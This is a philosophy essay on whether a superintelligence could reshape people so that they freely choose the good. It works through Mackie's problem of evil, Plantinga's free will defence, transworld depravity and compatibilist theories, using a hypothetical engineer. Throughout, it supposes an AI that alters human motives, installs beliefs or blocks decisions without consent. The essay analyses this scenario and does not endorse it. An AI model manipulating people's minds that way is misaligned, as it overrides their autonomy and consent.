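# Whether a superintelligence could reshape humans to freely choose the good

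## The question, the kinds of freedom, and five ways to make people good

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. A benevolent superintelligence that could alter human minds could probably make people behave better than they do. The harder question is whether people it had made reliably good would still be free. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955) raised a theological version of this question in *Evil and Omnipotence*, when he asked why an omnipotent and wholly good God did not make people who always freely choose the good. Philosophers of religion have argued over the answer ever since. Two other fields are relevant: the theory of free will and the more recent debate over moral enhancement, which means deliberately improving someone's moral motives, judgement or conduct.

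### Mara and the five ways

Mara, a hypothetical engineer, has found a safety defect in a product her firm is about to ship. Reporting it will delay the launch and cost her a bonus. Nobody else has noticed it. She half believes the defect will never hurt anyone, mostly because it suits her to believe so, and she is about to leave it out of her test report.

Suppose a powerful shaper wants her to report it. A shaper here is anyone who deliberately forms or alters another agent's dispositions, whether a god, a neuroscientist or an AI. The shaper could get her to report it in at least five ways.

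The shaper could choose which people exist or how they begin. Given enough foresight, it could bring into the world only people who would report the defect, or it could give Mara the genes and upbringing of someone who cares little about bonuses. This is closest to what Mackie had in mind, since he thought that if a person can freely choose well once, it is logically possible for her to freely choose well every time. An honest temperament makes honest reports more likely, but to be sure that Mara will report this defect this afternoon, the shaper would have to foresee everything that will ever act on her.

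The shaper could also leave Mara as she is and stop her from making the wrong decision. Mackie raised this possibility too, asking why God should not let people will rightly but step in when he sees them beginning to will wrongly. Mara keeps her greed and her convenient beliefs, and the shaper does nothing on days when she would have done the right thing anyway. When she starts to settle on concealment, it blocks her. It has to act before she decides, because if it only jams her keyboard afterwards, she has already made a bad choice. Blocking concealment also doesn't by itself produce a report. Mara is still undecided, and the shaper may have to keep blocking her until reporting is the only option left.

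Altering Mara's motives would intervene earlier in the process that leads to her choice. The shaper could weaken her interest in money or strengthen her concern for strangers without changing her beliefs. She would see the same two options and the same bonus, but the bonus would no longer be enough to sway her. Changing motives is imprecise, though, because a more tender-hearted Mara might hide the defect to protect her colleagues' jobs.

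If the shaper instead installs a moral belief, Mara finds herself certain that one must never conceal a safety defect. The belief is true, or nearly so, but she did not reach it through reasons, and she may be unable to defend it or to recognise a case it does not fit. It may also fail to motivate her, since people can be sure that something is wrong and still do it.

Strengthening Mara's moral judgement means improving the abilities she uses to reach a conclusion, without supplying the conclusion itself. These abilities include picturing the people who will use the product, noticing when she believes something because it is convenient, and following an argument to a conclusion she dislikes. If she reasons better, she will probably see that she should report the defect, but she might also come to disagree with the shaper about something else. The shaper therefore gives up some control over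 what she will think, and it has no guarantee that she will act on what she concludes.

Changing motives, installing beliefs and strengthening judgement all count as moral enhancement when done for a moral purpose. Moral enhancement can work through conversation and teaching; when it uses drugs, genes or brain stimulation, it is called moral bioenhancement. Real interventions will not always fit neatly into one of these categories. A drug that made Mara less anxious about money might also let her think more clearly about the defect, which would change both her motives and her judgement.

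### Two things people want from free will

How much of Mara's freedom survives each of these depends on what freedom is. Philosophers have mostly debated that question in relation to determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event, including choices. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world long before Mara's birth already settled what she would put in her report. Her deliberation still matters because it is one of the causes of what she writes, but its outcome was also settled before she was born.

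Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if it is determined. Incompatibilists hold that no determined action is free, or at least none whose whole causal history was determined. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, and so that determinism is false of at least some choices. (The political view of the same name is unrelated.) Other incompatibilists doubt that anyone has free will.

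These camps are partly arguing about different things, because people want at least two things from free will. One is the ability to do otherwise, which means being able to choose differently at the moment of choice. The other is to be the source of one's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents a separate argument against compatibilism based on each.

According to the argument from alternatives, Mara acts freely only if she could have done otherwise. Determinism allows only one future given the actual past and laws of nature, so in a deterministic world she could not have done otherwise and does not act freely. Peter van Inwagen's version, the Consequence Argument, focuses on what is up to us. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born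 is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

Compatibilists from Hobbes to A. J. Ayer answered that "Mara could have reported the defect" means that she would have reported it if she had wanted or chosen to. That can be true in a deterministic world, where a different want would have led to a different act. The answer fails in cases like Danielle's, also from the encyclopedia. A psychological condition makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so she was not able to pick it up.

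So the freedom to do otherwise seems to require a stronger ability, the ability to choose differently with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including Danielle's condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will calls this the "all-in" sense, and determinism does rule it out. Some critics reply that this is not the sense that matters for freedom. A shaper could make it certain that Mara will never want to hide a defect and still leave her conditional ability untouched, since she would hide it if she wanted to. If freedom requires only that ability, it is very easy to preserve. But if it requires the all-in ability, a shaper that makes the right choice inevitable has removed her freedom, and one that leaves the choice open can improve the odds of a good choice but cannot guarantee it.

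Freedom can also mean being the source of one's actions. Mara produces the event when she picks up a cup of coffee, whereas her heartbeat happens to her. Nobody disputes that she is a source in this sense. Incompatibilists require her to be an ultimate source, which means that something necessary for the act must begin with her and nothing outside her may already be sufficient to bring it about. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for her every act existed before she was born. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid argued that if another being causes a person's choice, whether immediately or through instruments under its direction, the choice is "the act and deed of that being", and so is the credit or blame for it. His conclusion bears directly on shapers. Locke had already found this sort of demand confused. He thought that asking whether a man is free to will what he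 wills means imagining one act of will behind another, without end.

One of the two wants can be met without the other. If a random event in Mara's brain determined whether she reported the defect, she might have gone either way, but it would be strange to call her the source of the outcome. An engineer who spent twenty years making herself honest may now find concealment unthinkable. She has lost an alternative, but her honesty looks more her own than most people's.

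### Choices that are free on paper

After the shaper has reduced Mara's interest in money, nobody threatens her. She wants to report the defect, has thought about why, and does it. Hobbes held that a person is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do, and by that standard she is free. Some compatibilists set a harder test, requiring harmony between what a person desires and what she values, or between her desires and her desires about those desires. A competent shaper would create that harmony, so the new Mara would pass this test too and be glad to be as she is.

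Many people will still feel that something is missing, and the two wants suggest two possible explanations. One is that Mara, like Danielle, may be doing what she pleases while another option that looks open is closed to her. It is unclear how much this should trouble anyone. Danielle's incapacity is unrelated to any reason for preferring black puppies, whereas Mara's would keep her from doing something there is excellent reason not to do.

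The other candidate is her history, since her motives came from somebody else's plan. Compatibilists disagree about whether such a history matters, as a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains. Harry Frankfurt thought that only the structure of a person's mind at the time of acting matters. On his view, if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is morally responsible for what the character leads her to do, because circumstances outside our control form all of us. Others think freedom depends on a person's history, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if no doctor could tell by looking. If they are right, two engineers with identical minds could file identical reports, and only one of them would do so freely.

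So accepting compatibilism does not settle Mara's case. A compatibilist may think that ordinary causes leave people free and that a shaper's causes do not, but then has to explain the relevant difference. Incompatibilists doubt that there is one. They argue that if a manipulated Mara is not free, then neither is an engineer whose genes and childhood determined her conduct just as thoroughly.

The question is partly about responsibility. Many philosophers use "free will" to mean whatever control a person needs over her acts to deserve praise or blame for them, so a dispute about freedom is often a dispute about what people deserve. But there is more than one kind of responsibility, and a person may have one kind without another. When we call the altered Mara honest, we judge her character, and on some views that judgement can be fitting even if she could not have acted otherwise. That she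 deserves praise for reporting the defect is a further claim, and a shaper's involvement threatens it more directly, so she could be a good engineer without having earned credit for being one.

### A creator and a latecomer

The shortest of the prominent forecasts is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%, though this is a somewhat lower bar than superintelligence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives that about a 20% chance, and his median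 for full automation is 2040. They differ mainly over whether AI systems that do AI research could keep making much better successors without matching growth in computing power and data.

None of these dates is for a machine that can rewrite a person's motives, or for one that would do so only for her good. Both are assumptions of the question. Even on those assumptions, a superintelligence would differ from Mackie's God, who makes people from nothing. Mackie considers how a determinist might argue that a human mechanic determines how a machine will behave by choosing its materials and structure, but doesn't know everything about either. God's creation, on this argument, is "total", and God is omniscient, so he both determines and foresees everything his creatures do. Mackie grants this, but thinks it is irrelevant to his point there, which is about whether God could still control his creatures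 after making them.

An AI would be more like the mechanic, working on a machine that has already been running for decades. It might influence how future people begin, for example by selecting embryos or designing schools, but that would do nothing about the report on Mara's desk. An AI would mostly have to alter people who already have habits, attachments and views about who may interfere with their minds. Altering such a person raises a question of consent that creating one does not, because before creation there is nobody to ask.

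## Mackie's argument and Plantinga's reply

Mackie asked his question to rule out one explanation of why God allows evil. He thought that God could not be both omnipotent and wholly good if evil exists. Theists had often replied that some evils are parts of greater goods, as pain is part of bearing pain bravely. Mackie called pleasure a first-order good and pain a first-order evil. Sympathy and heroism are second-order goods, because they are responses to first-order evils, and cruelty and cowardice are second-order evils. The theists' reply might explain why God allows pain, but not why he allows cruelty.

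Theists explain the cruelty by appealing to free will. They treat freedom as a third-order good, more valuable than sympathy or heroism would be if God had produced them deterministically. They hold that people who have freedom will sometimes misuse it, and that those people, rather than God, are to blame for the cruelty. Mackie thought the idea of free will was incoherent, but he also argued that God could have given people freedom without the cruelty.

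### From one good choice to all of them

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People sometimes freely choose the good.
2. If a person can without contradiction freely choose the good once, she can without contradiction do so every time.
3. So there could be people who always freely choose the good.
4. An omnipotent God can bring about anything that involves no contradiction.
5. So an omnipotent God could have made people who always freely choose the good.
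6. A wholly good God who could make such people would make them, because they are better than people who sometimes choose evil.
7. People sometimes choose evil.
8. So there is no God who is both omnipotent and wholly good.

Theists had written as if God had to choose between harmless automata and free people who sometimes go wrong. Mackie thought they had overlooked the "obviously better possibility" of free people who always go right.

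The inference from what is possible on any one occasion to what is possible on every occasion seems safe here, because an honest report from Mara today does not rule out an honest report tomorrow. This kind of inference can fail in other cases. For example, any runner in a race might win it, but they cannot all win. Mackie's main critics accept the inference here and object to step 4 instead.

A theist might say instead that someone who never chose wrongly would not be free. Mackie thought that this would turn freedom into randomness. God made people's characters, so if their characters determine their wrong choices, God is responsible for those choices. To avoid this conclusion, the theist has to say that the choices do not come from people's characters. But then it is hard to see what the choices have to do with anyone's will, or why the freedom to make them is worth so much cruelty. Libertarians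 reply that a person can settle a choice that her character leaves open, and that such a choice is neither determined nor random. Mackie's argument does not rule this out, but libertarians still have to explain how it works.

### Stepping in and letting go

Mackie reasoned that if God could step in when people begin to will wrongly but chooses not to, he must think that a free choice is worth having even when it is wrong, and that removing the wrongness and the freedom together would be a loss. Theists do not usually talk about sin that way. Mackie concluded that their only way out is to say that God has made people so free that he cannot control them.

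This leads to what Mackie called the Paradox of Omnipotence, the question of whether an omnipotent being can make something it cannot afterwards control. If it can, there is something it cannot do once it has made the thing, and if it cannot, there is already something it cannot do. Mackie compared this with asking whether a sovereign parliament can pass a law that binds every later parliament. His solution was to separate the power to act from the power to decide what powers things will have. God might once have had unlimited power to assign powers and used it to make people independent, but his own power to act would have been limited from then on.

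The paradox arises only for omnipotent beings. As Mackie noted, it makes sense to say that a mechanic has built a machine he can't control. If a superintelligence permanently locked itself out of Mara's mind, it would have less power than before, but that would not be paradoxical.

### Flew and the word "free"

Antony Flew published a parallel argument in the same year, in *Divine Omnipotence and Human Freedom*, and made its compatibilism explicit. He took freedom to require only the conditional ability to do otherwise, which a person can have even if their choices are causally determined. He therefore saw no contradiction in God arranging the laws of nature so that everyone always freely chooses to do right. Alvin Plantinga quoted the main passages and answered them in *The Free Will Defence* in 1965.

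Plantinga thought this stretched the word "free", but he was willing to accept Flew's usage. He called an act "unfettered" if it is free in Flew's sense and no causes determine it. The theist can then say that a world with both good and bad unfettered acts is better than one with only good, fettered acts. Plantinga concluded that Flew's objection was merely verbal. That seems hasty, because a compatibilist can accept the new word and still ask why unfettered acts are worth more.

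In *God, Freedom, and Evil*, Plantinga (1977) compared Flew's kind of view to claiming that jail does not limit a man's freedom, on the grounds that he could come and go as he pleased if he were not in jail. Plantinga took Mackie more seriously because he read him as making a claim that does not depend on determinism, namely that God could have made people who would always have chosen well even though nothing determined their choices.

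### Possible worlds that God cannot bring about

In Plantinga's terms, a person is free with respect to an action if no earlier conditions or causal laws determine whether she will do it. An action is morally significant for her if doing it would be wrong and refraining right, or vice versa. She is significantly free when she is free with respect to a morally significant action. Mara is significantly free if nothing determines whether she will report the defect. She may also be free when she chooses a breakfast cereal, but that choice normally has no moral significance.

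A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Plantinga agrees with Mackie that in some possible worlds everyone is significantly free and nobody ever does wrong. But he denies that an omnipotent God could make whichever possible world he liked actual, an assumption he calls "Leibniz' Lapse". Leibniz inferred from it that this must be the best possible world, since a good God would have picked the best. Mackie inferred that there is no such God, since he thought this world was obviously not the best.

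Plantinga's example is Curley Smith, a mayor of Boston who takes a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition to a freeway. The man who bribed him later wonders whether $20,000 would have been enough. Suppose it would have been. There is still a possible world in which Curley is offered $20,000, is free to take it, and turns it down. But God cannot bring that world about. If he arranges the offer and leaves Curley free, Curley takes the money. If he makes Curley refuse, the refusal is not free. And if Curley would have refused $20,000, then God cannot bring about the world in which he freely accepts it. Either way, there are possible worlds that God cannot bring about, and which worlds these are depends partly on what Curley would freely do.

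Counterfactuals of freedom are truths about what a free person would do in some situation. Plantinga assumes that these truths exist and that God knows them but cannot choose them.

In 1965, Plantinga found an ambiguity in Mackie's argument. "God makes free people such that they always do right" can mean that God brings it about that they always do right, which is a contradiction on Plantinga's view of freedom. It can also mean that God makes free people and they always do right. That is consistent, but whether they do right is up to them, so God's goodness does not guarantee it.

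### Transworld depravity, with one person and one choice

Curley's case puts only some worlds out of God's reach. To answer Mackie, Plantinga needs it to be possible that God cannot bring about any world with moral good and no moral evil. For this he introduced a condition called transworld depravity. Mara suffers from it if and only if, for every possible world in which she is significantly free and does only what is right, there is an action and a segment of that world such that:

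1. in the segment, the action is morally significant for her;
2. in the segment, she is free with respect to the action;
3. the segment contains as much of that world as it can without settling whether she performs the action;
4. if the segment were actual, she would go wrong with respect to the action.

The fourth condition has to hold in the actual world. It is false in the world where she always does right.

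Suppose that in one of these worlds Mara makes only one morally significant free choice in her life, and she reports the defect. Apart from the report and everything that depends on it, that world includes the defect, the bonus, her convenient beliefs and her freedom to go either way. If she would hide the defect in exactly this situation, God cannot bring about the world in which she freely reports it. She will hide it if he sets up the situation and leaves her free, and she is not free if he makes her report it.

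If Mara suffers from transworld depravity, God can't get her to freely avoid all wrongdoing by trying a different world, such as one with a smaller bonus or a more conscientious boss. Whichever world he tried to create in which she is free and has a spotless record, she would get some action wrong. He could make her faultless only by taking away her freedom.

God could still create somebody else, so Plantinga applies the definition to essences, which lets it cover people who never exist. A person's essence is the set of properties that she could not have lacked, and nobody else could have all of them. To create a person is to create someone who has a particular essence. Plantinga claims it is possible that every essence of a created person suffers from transworld depravity. If they all did, God could avoid moral evil only by creating no significantly free people.

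Plantinga claims only that this is possible. He calls his argument a defence rather than a theodicy, which would try to give God's real reason for allowing evil. Mackie had alleged a contradiction, so Plantinga needs only one possible situation in which God and evil both exist. He illustrates the method with a simpler example, in which a crude behaviourist holds that nobody can think without moving his larynx. One can refute the behaviourist by describing a man who writes a paper on Kant while recovering from an operation on his larynx, without having to find such a man.

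Showing that a situation is possible helps much less in deciding what a superintelligence could do, since that depends on how people would actually choose. Transworld depravity is also milder than it sounds, because one wrong act in a lifetime is enough. It does not rule out God making a Mara who told one cruel lie as a child and never did wrong again. Plantinga himself says God might have been able to create worlds in which good very considerably outweighs evil.

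In his 1965 paper, Plantinga tried to account for the amount of evil. He suggested there might be only one set of possible free people who would do more good than evil, and that they would produce exactly as much evil as the world contains. That may be possible, but it gives us no reason to think that a powerful shaper couldn't produce reliably good people.

### Otte's correction

Many philosophers, including William Alston and William Rowe, credited Plantinga with solving the logical problem of evil. But Otte (2009), in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds*, showed that on the definition in Plantinga's *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), it is impossible for everyone to suffer from transworld depravity. That definition is based on what the person would do if God did everything he directly does in the faultless world, including after the choice, rather than on a segment that leaves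 the choice open.

In Otte's example, Adam's only free choice is whether to kill himself. He decides not to, and God then announces that Adam has chosen well and makes him ruler of Eden. If God did all this, Adam must have chosen well, so it cannot be true that he would have gone wrong in that case. Adam therefore cannot suffer from transworld depravity. The version in *God, Freedom, and Evil* seems to avoid this problem, because its segment cannot contain anything that settles the choice.

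Otte first tried counting only what God does up to the moment of choice. But if God knows the future, he might tell the angels beforehand that Adam will choose well, and the same problem returns. Leaving out facts that depend on the future solves the case of the angels but not that of Abel, Adam's son. If Adam kills himself, Abel never exists and so never does anything wrong.

Under Otte's final definition, a person suffers from transworld depravity if, for every world in which she is significantly free and always does right, there is some morally significant choice that she would have got wrong had God brought about that world's whole history up to that point. This history includes other people's free choices but not predictions. According to the blogger exapologist (2009), Plantinga agreed with Otte's points.

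Under the corrected definition, a person who suffers from transworld depravity must go wrong at her first free choice. Suppose Mara would make ten good choices and then a bad one. God could end the world after the first good choice, and that world would contain moral good and no moral evil. If Mara suffered from transworld depravity, God could not create such a world, so she does not suffer from it. It is much harder to believe that every possible person would go wrong at the first free choice than that everyone would go wrong eventually.

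Otte therefore proposed a weaker defence. God cannot bring about a faultless world if even one person would go wrong at the first free choice in it, however well everyone else would behave. The defence requires only that it be possible that every faultless world has such a person. Otte also gave a version for philosophers who doubt that there are any counterfactuals of freedom, which requires only that, for each faultless world, it is false that the people making the first choices would have chosen rightly. He admitted that he had not proved either version to be logically possible and claimed only that nobody can rule it out, which is less than Plantinga set out to show.

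*A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* may raise a deeper problem. It describes two morally perfect worlds and argues that God must always be able to bring about at least one of them if there are counterfactuals of freedom of the kind Plantinga assumed. If that is right, a defender of free will would do better to give up that assumption than to keep adjusting the definition.

### What Mackie said in 1982

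Mackie returned to the argument in *The Miracle of Theism*, published posthumously in 1982. According to Hebblethwaite's *Freedom, Evil and Farrer* (1985), he conceded that God could not make people freely choose the good, because that is a contradiction, but still thought God could have made people such that they would always freely choose it. God could do this without producing each choice, by giving people desires that always led them to pursue the good and arranging for the facts to cause their beliefs in the proper way. This proposal closely resembles the case of a shaper who alters Mara's motives and then leaves her alone, and it depends on compatibilism.

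Hebblethwaite doubts that such creatures would be persons. He thinks that reasoning requires being able to stand back from every causal process and judge whether an argument is good, and that someone whose beliefs were simply caused by the facts would not be doing this. A compatibilist can answer that weighing an argument may be how the facts cause the belief. If Mara checks the test data and concludes that the product is dangerous, she is still reasoning even though the data caused her belief.

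In the same book Mackie withdrew the charge of contradiction. Sterba (2024), in *God and Purported Logical Arguments from Evil and Suffering*, quotes him as granting that the problem of evil does not show the central doctrines of theism to be inconsistent. Mackie had come to accept that a good God could allow "absorbed" evils, which greater goods logically require and outweigh, such as suffering that somebody meets with kindness. He added that whether this solved the problem was another question, and he still wanted to know why God had not made free people who only do right.

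Sterba thinks Mackie had already answered this. If God may allow absorbed evils, God may choose not to make people who never do wrong. But that follows only if the wrongs people do are absorbed. Sterba agrees that whether all the world's evils are absorbed is a separate question, and if some are not, Mackie can still ask about those.

### Almeida's restored argument

*The Logical Problem of Evil Regained* (Almeida, 2012) tries to defend Mackie's claim about God's power without relying on compatibilism. Almeida argues that God cannot be wrong, so if he predicts that everyone he creates will always do right, they will. A prediction does not cause what it predicts, so they will do right freely. Since an omnipotent God can always make this prediction, he can always bring about a faultless world.

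The weak point is whether God can make that prediction when people would in fact go wrong. Otte holds that God cannot announce that something happened if it did not. Almeida replies that in special cases a present act can require something else to have been different, so if God made the announcement, people would have to have chosen well. But Almeida also says that what a perfect predictor predicts depends on what people freely do, which seems to leave control with the people. Similarly, pushing the needle of an infallible barometer could not bring on sunshine. A superintelligence could not use this method in any case, because its predictions could be wrong.

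Almeida then argues that even with this claim restored, Mackie's conclusion does not follow. Suppose that God exists in every possible world and in each one makes only people who always do right. Then no one does wrong in any possible world. If Smith refrains from stealing Jones's bicycle, there is no possible world in which he steals it, so on a libertarian view he did not refrain freely, and his restraint has no moral value. The same is true of every act by everyone. But a morally perfect world has to contain significantly free people, so there would be no morally perfect worlds for God to make, and the supposition contradicts itself. It must therefore be possible that God can make a faultless world and does not.

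Pruss had already made a similar argument in *A New Free Will Defense* (2002). If God's nature forbade him to create anyone who would do wrong, then no creature could possibly do wrong, and so no creature could be significantly free. Pruss does not use counterfactuals of freedom, and most of his arguments do not assume incompatibilism. Neither he nor Almeida gives a reason to think that a superintelligence would destroy people's freedom by succeeding in getting them to choose the good. Almeida's argument depends on God's existing in every possible world, but in some possible worlds nobody ever builds a superintelligence and Mara hides the defect. A libertarian would have to object instead that the superintelligence had determined Mara's choices in the world where it was built.

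### What each side has to deny

Plantinga accepts that there could be people who always freely choose the good, so he has to deny step 4 of Mackie's argument, that an omnipotent God can bring about anything that involves no contradiction. He relies on the premise that nobody acts freely if something else causes her to act as she does. If that premise is true, a superintelligence could not guarantee that Mara would freely be honest, however well it understood her.

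Mackie and Flew have to deny that premise. Adams (1973) pointed out in *Middle Knowledge* that if they are right, God can presumably bring about a world in which Curley freely turns down the bribe. In that case, not every created person's essence suffers from transworld depravity, and Plantinga's defence fails.

Someone who shares Plantinga's view of freedom can still defend step 5, that God could have made people who always freely choose the good. But she has to deny that God might have been unable to create a faultless world with free people, whichever people he chose to create. Almeida accepts step 5 and denies step 6, that a wholly good God who could make such people would make them.

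## How much the argument depends on the theory of free will

Compatibilists reject Plantinga's premise about causes and freedom, and without it, creating free people who never do wrong looks easy for God. In *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defense*, Turner (2013) sets out the usual argument that, among all the laws and initial conditions God could choose, some would surely produce a deterministic universe where people meet every compatibilist condition for freedom and never do wrong.

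A superintelligence would have to put the existing Mara into a state that leads her to act rightly in whatever circumstances she meets. Compatibilism implies that this need not take away her freedom, but not that it is possible. Sennett's *The Free Will Defense and Determinism* separates compatibilism, a claim about concepts, from soft determinism, a claim about the world. A compatibilist can hold that determined choices would be free and still think that human choices involve some chance. God could avoid this problem by making a deterministic world, but an AI would have to work with whatever chance there is in Mara's brain, so it might make it very likely, but not certain, that she makes her report.

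### Three conditions and a reshaped Mara

Hobbes's condition for acting freely, the simplest compatibilist one, is that a person does what she wants to do. Mara can meet it even when the shaper has altered her motives, but not when she wanted to conceal and reports only after the shaper has blocked concealment.

The condition is too easy to meet, since an addict who hates his addiction also satisfies a desire of his own when he takes the drug. Frankfurt addressed this problem in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). First-order desires are desires to do things, and second-order desires are desires about which desires to have. Frankfurt cares most about second-order desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but his craving always moves him instead, so he takes the drug against his will.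 A willing addict has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it and would revive it if it faded. He takes the drug freely, because he wants this craving to move him. His will is still not free, because the craving would have moved him even if he had wanted a different desire to do so.

A reshaped Mara could resemble either addict. If the shaper strengthens her concern for strangers but she still wishes she were a hard-headed careerist, that concern drives her the way the craving drives the unwilling addict. If the shaper also changes her second-order desires to match, she reports the defect freely. But if her concern would have made her report it even if she didn't want it to, she is like the willing addict, and acts freely without having free will.

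The shaper might also make Mara freer. If she has wished for years that money mattered less to her, weakening her interest in it gives her the will she already wanted. Frankfurt saw nothing incoherent in one agent being responsible for another's free will. Installing a belief could have the opposite effect. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson traced unfree action to the gap between what a person values and what she is moved to do. Before the intervention, Mara half believed that hiding the defect was harmless. If she is now certain that it is wrong but still hides it to get the bonus, the shaper has created that gap.

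None of this tests whether Mara would notice if honesty were a mistake. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory does. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give its exact conditions. A person has the control that responsibility requires when her action comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It must meet two requirements:

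- It is regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones. In a range of possible situations where she has sufficient reason to act differently, she would recognise that reason, and the situations form an understandable pattern. Someone who would see that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, fails this requirement.
- It is at least weakly reactive. In at least one possible situation she would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it.

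A shaper can do a lot within these requirements. It can be certain that Mara will report every defect she finds, as long as she would have kept quiet in some situation that never arises, such as one in which a kidnapper would kill a colleague if she spoke. An installed belief is more likely to fail the requirements, because it might lead her to file the report whatever the consequences.

Todd and Tognazzini think the theory counts some people as responsible who should not be. Their character Tony slaps an acquaintance to amuse his friends. He can see anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not this acquaintance's. He responds to reasons well enough overall to count as responsible under the theory, yet it seems unfair to blame him. They consider repairing the theory by requiring that the agent be able to recognise the sufficient reason that actually counts against the act. If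 the shaper gave Mara a similar blind spot, so that she could not see the bonus as any reason to stay quiet, this requirement would not rule her out, because the bonus was never a sufficient reason to hide a defect. A shaper that blinds people only to bad reasons for doing wrong may therefore leave them with all the control this theory requires.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Derk Pereboom, a critic of compatibilism, reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer considers an agent responsible if someone designed them from the start of life, but not if they are under direct and immediate manipulation. A one-time change to an adult's motives falls somewhere between these cases, and whether that person is responsible afterward depends on how much a person's history matters.

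If each intervention succeeds in getting the defect reported, the results are roughly these:

| Intervention | She does what she wants | She is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by | She acts from her own reasons-responsive mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who exists or how they begin | Yes | Yes, if her second-order desires match | Yes, on Fischer's view |
| Blocking the wrong decision | Only if the block goes unused | Only if the block goes unused | Only if the block goes unused |
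| Altering motives | Yes | Yes, if she endorses the new motives | Responsive, but perhaps not her own |
| Installing a belief | Yes, if the belief moves her | Yes, if she wants it to move her | Doubtful if she cannot see exceptions |
| Strengthening judgement | Yes | Usually | Yes, most clearly |

### Whether a compatibilist can use the free will defence

If most of these interventions leave people free, compatibilists seem unable to explain why God did not use them. Bishop (1993), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, argued that libertarians face almost the same problem. God could give people a starting psychology that made right choices very likely, leave them open to temptation, and step in only when a choice was about to go wrong. God would then bring about what the person's own reasons already favoured. Bishop accepted that the person would not act freely at that moment, but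 thought this loss of freedom too small to justify all the evil God could have prevented. Libertarians who think the agent herself must bring about a free act will see a much bigger loss, because God acts in her place in those moments.

Bishop solved this by treating freedom as a condition for something more valuable, loving relationships that no outsider has contrived. A marriage is no worse because a matchmaker introduced the couple, but someone who discovered that a hidden manipulator had arranged every free choice in her relationship would be right to feel betrayed. God might therefore allow evil to leave people's love uncontrived. But if God knowingly picks a deterministic world, he contrives every relationship in it. Bishop concluded that God would have to make an indeterministic world, and was not sure that an omnipotent creator could avoid contriving relationships even there.

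Perszyk (1999), in *Compatibilism and the free will defence*, replied that this solution is arguably inconsistent with compatibilism, and that Bishop had shown instead that the defence requires libertarianism about fully free agency. Bishop can say that contrived love would still be free but worth less. They then disagree partly about whether being uncontrived makes love freer or just better. Either way, a superintelligence that altered only Mara's honesty at work would contrive much less than one that redesigned everybody's affections.

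Turner defends a different kind of compatibilism, on which a determined act can be free, but not if it depends on someone else's will. If a shaper arranges things to get Mara to report the defect, knowing that the arrangements will causally determine her to do so, she does not report it freely. So if God chose a universe because everyone in it does right, their right actions would be unfree.

God could still improve the odds of good conduct. Turner imagines God decreeing that there be a cat with probability 0.75 or a mouse with probability 0.25, and leaving the outcome to chance. God could likewise choose some features of a deterministic universe because they make good conduct likely, and leave the exact starting positions of its particles to chance. Events would then follow deterministically, but God would not have arranged them to produce any particular person's choice. If God later moved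 a particle to prevent a crime, the would-be criminal would not freely refrain from it, and the change might lead someone else to do wrong.

Turner claims only that this position is coherent. Furlong (2019), in *Divine Determinism and the Free Will Defense*, agrees that it lets one sort of compatibilist use the free will defence, but expects that many people who believe God determines everything will be wary of it.

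Turner's principle is awkward for a superintelligence because it depends on the shaper's purpose. If a doctor treats Mara's anxiety about money for her own comfort, foreseeing that she will then report the defect, the principle does not make her report unfree. But her report is unfree under the principle if the shaper gives her the same treatment to get the report, knowing it will work. Her brain could be in exactly the same state in both cases, so anyone who judges freedom only by how a person's mind works at the time will find this difference hard to accept. The principle is less of a problem for a shaper that strengthens her judgement without knowing what she will decide.

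### Choosing only among good options

Libertarians cannot accept a shaper that determines which option Mara chooses, but they might accept one that leaves her only good options. Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF!*, argues that God could have given people "good-oriented libertarian freedom". These people would understand evil acts but find them repugnant and never want to do them. Cowan suggests that a similar proposal by Peter Geach might involve people who never even think of doing evil, but finds this implausible because knowing what is right seems to involve knowing what is wrong. People with good-oriented freedom would choose among several good options, and nothing would determine which one they took. Transworld depravity is no obstacle to this proposal, because anything these people would freely do is good.

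With this kind of freedom, Mara could not hide the defect, but she could still choose whether to send the report and go home or give up her weekend to trace the units already shipped. Plantinga held that creatures capable of moral good must be capable of moral evil. Cowan replies, using an idea from Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe, that a choice can matter morally if one option is better than the other, even if neither is wrong. If Mara freely gives up her weekend, she does something good even though she could not have done wrong.

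This works only if people may sometimes do less than the best. If going home would be wrong, a Mara who cannot do wrong has to stay, and she can choose freely only between equally good options. Even if going home is permissible, she is free to choose only how much good to do. She cannot choose whether to hide the defect, which is the choice Plantinga cared about.

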